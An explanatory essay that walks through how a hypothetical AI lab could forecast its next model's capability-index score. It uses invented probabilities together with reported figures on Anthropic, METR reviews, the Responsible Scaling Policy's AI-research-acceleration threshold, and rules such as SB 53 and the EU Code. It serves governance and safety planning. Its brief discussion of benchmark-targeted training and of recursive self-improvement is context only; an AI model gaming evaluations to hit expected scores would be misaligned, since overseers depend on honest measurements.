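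Caution may have been part of the reason. OpenAI had embarrassed itself in 2025 by falsely claiming to have solved Erdős problems, and a forecast that proves too modest does a company less harm than one that proves too bold. Amodei's remark about code was too bold, and his company had a coding product to sell. Public forecasts, whether modest or bold, may differ from what the staff privately expect.

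Anthropic gave METR its internal forecasts of future models' scores, in the same units as the results. Neither organization has published them, so outsiders can't compare their accuracy with that of a straight line through the public scores.

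## How would a lab put together a forecast for its next generation?

A hypothetical lab plans to release a new generation in June 2027, six months from now. Its best public model, released this week, scores 180 on a capability index with the same scale as Anthropic's AECI. The lab also has an internal model that scores 186. It has settled the recipe for its next pretraining run and expects to finish all training in four months, leaving two for testing. The lab's details and probabilities are invented, but the rates and errors it uses come from real companies.

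### Starting with a line

The lab begins with how fast scores have been rising. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The new model would score about 14.5 points more than the current one at the recent rate, or about 7.5 more at the earlier rate.

The recent rate depends heavily on where the forecaster puts the break in the trend. In Anthropic's fit, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a break at Claude Opus 4.5 gives 28.8 points a year. A break at the next model, Opus 4.6, gives 67.4, or 34 points by June. Most of that steepness comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) relays a related objection from Toby Ord. Ord treats Mythos as a one-time gain from a bigger training run and estimates that progress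 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic did not redact.

The imagined lab can't settle this argument, so it gives each rate a weight:

| Points a year | Where the rate comes from | Points in six months | Weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Anthropic before October 2025 | 7.5 | 20% |
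| 21 | Ord's reading | 10.5 | 30% |
| 29 | Anthropic's fit and METR's ratio | 14.5 | 40% |
| 45 | Three times the old rate, which METR would not find surprising | 22.5 | 10% |

The weighted average is 12.7 points, which puts the new model at about 193. Individual models also deviate from the trend line. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line through its earlier models, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Allowing for both sources of error, the lab estimates an 80% chance of a score between 186 and 199.

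### Using the models the lab already has

A lab can start its forecast from a newer model than outsiders, who have to start from the best public one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic's strongest internal model was about 7 points ahead of its strongest public one, or roughly three months of progress at 29 points a year.

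The imagined lab's internal model is 6 points ahead, so the lab starts its forecast at 186 and counts only the four months until training ends. Adding the 6 points to the 12.7 would count them twice, because the six-month trend already includes the progress behind the lab's current internal model. With the same weights, the four-month trend adds 8.5 points, giving a score of 194.5. The typical error falls from about 5 points to about 4, because the forecast covers less time.

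For this to work, the lab has to date all its models the same way. If it fits the line to release dates and then counts from the end of training, it mixes two kinds of dates that can be months apart.

The internal model is also a fallback, which the lab can train further and release if the new pretraining run goes badly.

### Adding the pretraining forecast

The lab has trained its ladder of small models with the new recipe. On the scale of Anthropic's published losses, its internal model has a loss of 0.230, and the ladder predicts 0.218 for the new base model, with an error of half a percent. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, each drop of 0.01 in loss went with a gain of about 6.6 index points. The predicted drop of 0.012 would therefore add about 8 points, giving the new model a predicted score of 194.

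Most of the error in this score comes from the conversion, which was off by up to 3.4 points even for Anthropic's own 2026 models.

This is a second estimate of the same step, so the lab averages 194.5 and 193.9 instead of adding anything. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't justify a narrower range, because both estimates assume that reinforcement learning (RL) will keep improving at its recent pace. A disagreement would have been more informative. If the ladder had predicted a loss of 0.225, the score would have been about 189, and the lab could have moved some of the computing budget to RL before spending it on pretraining.

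### Weighing the research that may be ready

The lab's researchers are working on several ideas that neither the line nor the ladder covers individually. Each needs a chance of working at full size, and a separate chance of being ready in time if it does work. All the figures are invented:

| Direction | Works at full size | Ready in time, if it works | Gain in index points | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
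| Longer, more realistic tasks for RL | 50% | 80% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Better automatic grading of open-ended answers | 30% | 50% | 4 | 0.6 |
| A new attention design | 20% | 5% | 3 | 0.03 |
| A way for the model to keep learning from its users | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.2 |

The attention design adds almost nothing to this forecast, even though it may be a good idea, because it would have to go into a pretraining recipe that the lab has already settled. It belongs in the forecast for the generation after this one. Ideas for RL can still be added after the pretraining recipe is settled.

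The list adds up to about 2 points, but the lab should not add all of them to the forecast, because the slope of the line already includes gains from ideas that worked out in time for earlier generations. The lab should add only the amount by which this list exceeds its usual one. Suppose the lab drew up lists the same way before earlier generations, and they were worth 1.5 points on average over an equally long period. The lab then adds the difference of 0.5, which brings the forecast to 194.7. A lab that has never kept such lists has no basis for adding anything.

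The four ideas may also fail together, since they depend on the same training software and the same staff. That leaves the average unchanged but makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

### Why a breakthrough should not go on top of the trend

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* suggests that the trend since 2024 is steep partly because of the large gain from reasoning models. A lab that extends this trend and also adds an allowance for a new method may therefore count that kind of gain twice.

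Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ordinary work adds 6 points a year to a field's scores and that a breakthrough worth 10 points arrives every two years on average. Over a long period, scores will rise by an average of 11 points a year, so a trend line fitted to them already includes the breakthroughs. A forecaster who takes the 11 and adds a 50% chance each year of a 10-point breakthrough counts breakthroughs twice and expects 16 points a year. After ten years, that forecast will be about 50 points too high. The forecaster could correctly reach 11 either by using the long-run trend alone or by adding 5 points a year for breakthroughs to the 6 from ordinary work.

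Whether to add anything for breakthroughs therefore depends on the period the line covers. The forecaster has to add them to a line fitted only to a quiet stretch, but a line fitted only to the aftermath of a breakthrough will be too steep unless gains of that size keep coming. The imagined lab's 29 points a year comes from a period that included a much bigger training run at Anthropic and a large increase in AI help with research, so the lab has no good reason to raise its average.

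The lab's forecast should still allow for a new method at the top of its range. Even on the strictest list of past paradigm shifts, the chance of a new one in any four-month period is about 7%. The lab lowers this to 5% because a method can help the next model only if the lab already has it working.

The same reasoning applies to failed runs. The line already includes the effect of past disappointments, which delayed the next record. The lab therefore splits its forecast into three outcomes and chooses their centers so that the average stays between 194 and 195:

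| Outcome | Probability | Central score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run goes roughly to plan | 80% | 195 | 4 |
| The run disappoints, and the lab trains its internal model further instead | 15% | 188 | 2 |
| A new method works at full size | 5% | 205 | 5 |

In the public record of large runs, 12% to 35% were disappointments, depending on what counts as one. The lab chose 15%, near the low end, because its small runs have shown no signs of trouble.

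Combining the three outcomes gives a median of 194 and an 80% chance of a score between 188 and 201. The expected jump from the current public model is about 14 points, with a range of 8 to 21.

The 29-point line alone would have given almost exactly the same median. The other steps gave the lab a range and a reason for each end of it. The range is wide in practice. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the new model could handle tasks from 3 to 18 times as long as the current one can.

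### Turning the score into abilities

Safety staff and product managers can't do much with a score of 194. For each ability they care about, the lab looks at how earlier models did on a test of it, extends that curve, and estimates the index level at which a model should pass. It treats each level as uncertain by about 3 points and combines that with the range above. These are invented examples:

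| Ability | Expected to appear at | Chance in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Completes half of the lab's own two-day engineering tasks unaided | 190 | 77% |
| Solves 10% of a fixed list of open mathematics problems | 198 | 26% |
| Invents a training method that beats the lab's best, without human ideas | 205 | 4% |

A 4% chance that the next model will have a given capability may be too small to plan a product around but large enough to justify a safety test, because running an unnecessary test is far less harmful than being unprepared for the capability.

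The wording of each test can greatly affect the forecast. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study listed in METR's *Notes*, found that the maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. An ability defined as "passes the tests" could therefore appear well before one defined as "the engineers accept the work". For any ability it intends to rely on, the lab should test models on its own past jobs and have its own engineers judge the results.

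The table also covers only abilities that somebody thought to list. A lab can use its track record to estimate the chance of finding an important ability that isn't on the list. If that happened in two of its last five generations, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%, that it will happen in the next one.

That figure doesn't identify what the lab should test for, but it can justify preparing for capabilities the lab didn't predict. The lab could set aside part of its testing time for staff and outside experts to try whatever they like, keep a list of problems no model has solved, and avoid promising a release date that leaves no time to respond to what the testing finds.

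### Checking the forecast afterwards

The lab should write the forecast down before the large run starts, with the date, the version of the index and the conditions for each test, such as how many attempts the model gets. The version matters because adding a benchmark to the index can change old scores. The lab should also give a copy to somebody else, such as an outside evaluator, so that nobody can change the forecast unnoticed.

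A single forecast for one new generation can't show whether a lab's 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time. The lab can learn this faster by forecasting many quantities, including the loss, individual benchmark scores and the date when training ends. Suppose it has made 20 forecasts with 80% ranges over several generations, and only 12 outcomes fell inside, when it should have expected about 16. If the ranges were right, 12 or fewer would fall inside only about 3% of the time, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

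The lab can correct the width of its ranges by checking how many past outcomes fell inside them. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the center and 60% within 0.84. If the lab's "80%" ranges contained 60% of outcomes, it should make the next ones about 1.5 times as wide (1.28/0.84). It shouldn't count every benchmark score as a separate outcome, because twenty scores for one model tend to miss the forecast in the same direction and are closer to two or three independent results than to 20.

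The lab can score its forecasts for the named abilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the ability appeared and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasts in the table above score 0.04 if only the engineering ability appears and 0.20 if the mathematics ability also appears.

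The lab should score a straight-line forecast the same way. If that forecast does as well over several generations, the extra steps are not improving accuracy, although they may still help show which assumption went wrong. Staff should also record every important ability that was not on the list but was found after release, since the reserve depends on that count.

### Forecasting as a duty

Companies have mostly made such forecasts for their own planning, but some must now provide them to others. METR has compiled a reference for lab staff on four sets of rules for frontier developers: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

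The EU Code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, explicitly calls for forecasts. A developer that signs its safety chapter sorts risks into tiers and describes the safeguards that each tier requires. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. The developer has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, but the Code sets no standard of accuracy. The imagined lab's table of abilities is close to such a forecast, except that it covers whether the next model will cross a line, not when a model will.

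SB 53 deals mainly with models that already exist. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and judge whether a model has reached one. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't require a date or a probability for a model that nobody has trained yet. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable", which gives a lab some reason to look ahead but doesn't specify how far.

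Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its existing voluntary safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will file one version for the law and keep another "for real".

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing risk reports, with some redactions, and the company aims to have outsiders review them. The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would cross it if AI doubled the rate of progress compared with 2018 to 2024.

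An earlier version of the policy expressed this in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold increase. That version counted projected increases as well as observed ones, so a forecast alone could have triggered the threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity, according to a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Productivity would double much sooner than the rate of progress, because researchers also have to wait for experiments.

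Crossing the threshold has fairly loose consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then has to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, safeguards and other areas. Rodriguez describes the plan as making the models much harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside the company's AI development.

Anthropic and its reviewers disagreed about the evidence for most of 2026. In its review of the February risk report, METR agreed that the risk from research automation was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

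The August report said that progress had sped up, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty. According to Rodriguez, METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving her own view rather than the team's, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said the same in a filing for its stock market listing. It based the judgment on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications.

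Data this noisy make it hard to judge whether the speed-up has passed a threshold of exactly two. METR's interval for the speed-up in index scores, 1.5 to 2.8, leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. METR also compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is 2018 to 2024. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, mostly without help from AI, so progress could be more than twice as fast as in the policy's baseline period even if AI's own contribution were still small. Deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore requires an estimate of what caused the speed-up, which is the part of METR's evidence that the public can least examine.

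METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics during its 11 weeks of access, and Anthropic later cited expected models in its filing. A duty to forecast ought to work this way, because security improvements take longer to build than a model takes to train. But the public can't check the forecasts. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. That is a strong argument for redacting methods but a much weaker one for redacting a single predicted score. METR could hold the prediction and publish how far off it was after the model's release, which would tell rivals nothing they hadn't already learned from the release.

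### When AI speeds up the research

The imagined lab's line assumes that research will continue at its recent pace, but that pace will rise if better models make the lab's researchers faster. As hugobowne points out in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an index can't show this in time, because its slope reflects the work that went into a model and not what the model will contribute to the next one.

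How much this matters depends on how far ahead the lab is looking. Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the old rate of 15.5 points a year, and that the multiple rises by 0.6 every six months, an invented figure:

| Period ahead | Gain if the pace stays the same | Gain if the pace keeps rising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 points | 17 points | 2 points |
| 1 year | 29 points | 39 points | 9 points |
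| 2 years | 59 points | 96 points | 37 points |

The difference is well inside the lab's range for the June release, but for a model due in two years it is larger than the whole jump the lab expects from its next generation. The lab can therefore use the old rates for the model it is about to train, but shouldn't rely on them for the one after that.

To see a change in pace early, the lab needs to measure the research itself. The obvious measures, such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person, are hard to convert into how much more researchers get done. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The lab would then have to estimate how much faster staff output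 speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research estimated that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest several measures companies could track instead of relying on one number, including how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how spending is split between staff and computers. A lab whose researchers move from writing code to reviewing it should expect faster progress before any index shows it. Forecasters who lacked this kind of data did badly in 2026. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

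Chan and colleagues also warn that if AI accelerates research, a single decision to develop the next model could lead to a much larger jump in capabilities than it does today. The lab would then have fewer chances to act on a forecast, and each would matter more.

### When the lab changes its own plans

A lab partly controls what it is forecasting, because it decides when to start a run, how much computing power to give it and whether to release the result. In 2026, for example, Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January.

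Suppose the imagined lab does the same and delays its run by two months. If it keeps the June release date, it loses two months of work, or about 5 points at the recent rate. If it moves the release to August, the new model should score about as well as planned, or slightly better because more research will be ready. But the lab's best public model in June will be either the current one, at 180, or a version of its internal model, at perhaps 188. The lab's forecast of its best public score in June will then differ from its forecast of the next generation's score.

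The lab should therefore state what its forecast assumes about the run's start date, its computing power, and the rules for release. If management changes one of these conditions, the forecasters should openly cancel the forecast and issue a new one. They should not cancel it because the run went badly, since the forecast was supposed to cover that outcome. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart unless the lab wrote the conditions down first.

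The lab's reaction to a forecast can also change the outcome. If the forecast gives a dangerous ability a 26% chance, the lab may remove some data from training, and the ability may then fail to appear. The 26% applied to the original plan, so this outcome doesn't make it wrong. Staff who know that management expects an index score of 194 may also train toward the benchmarks in the index until the model reaches that score. To guard against this, the lab can withhold some tests from the people who train the model and use those tests to score the forecast.

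Financial incentives can also bias the forecast. Predicting that a model will cross a safety threshold commits the lab to expensive work, while predicting a big jump may please investors. Forecasters will know which answer their managers would prefer. It would help to assign the forecast to staff whose pay doesn't depend on the release date, and to have an outside evaluator keep the record of past errors.
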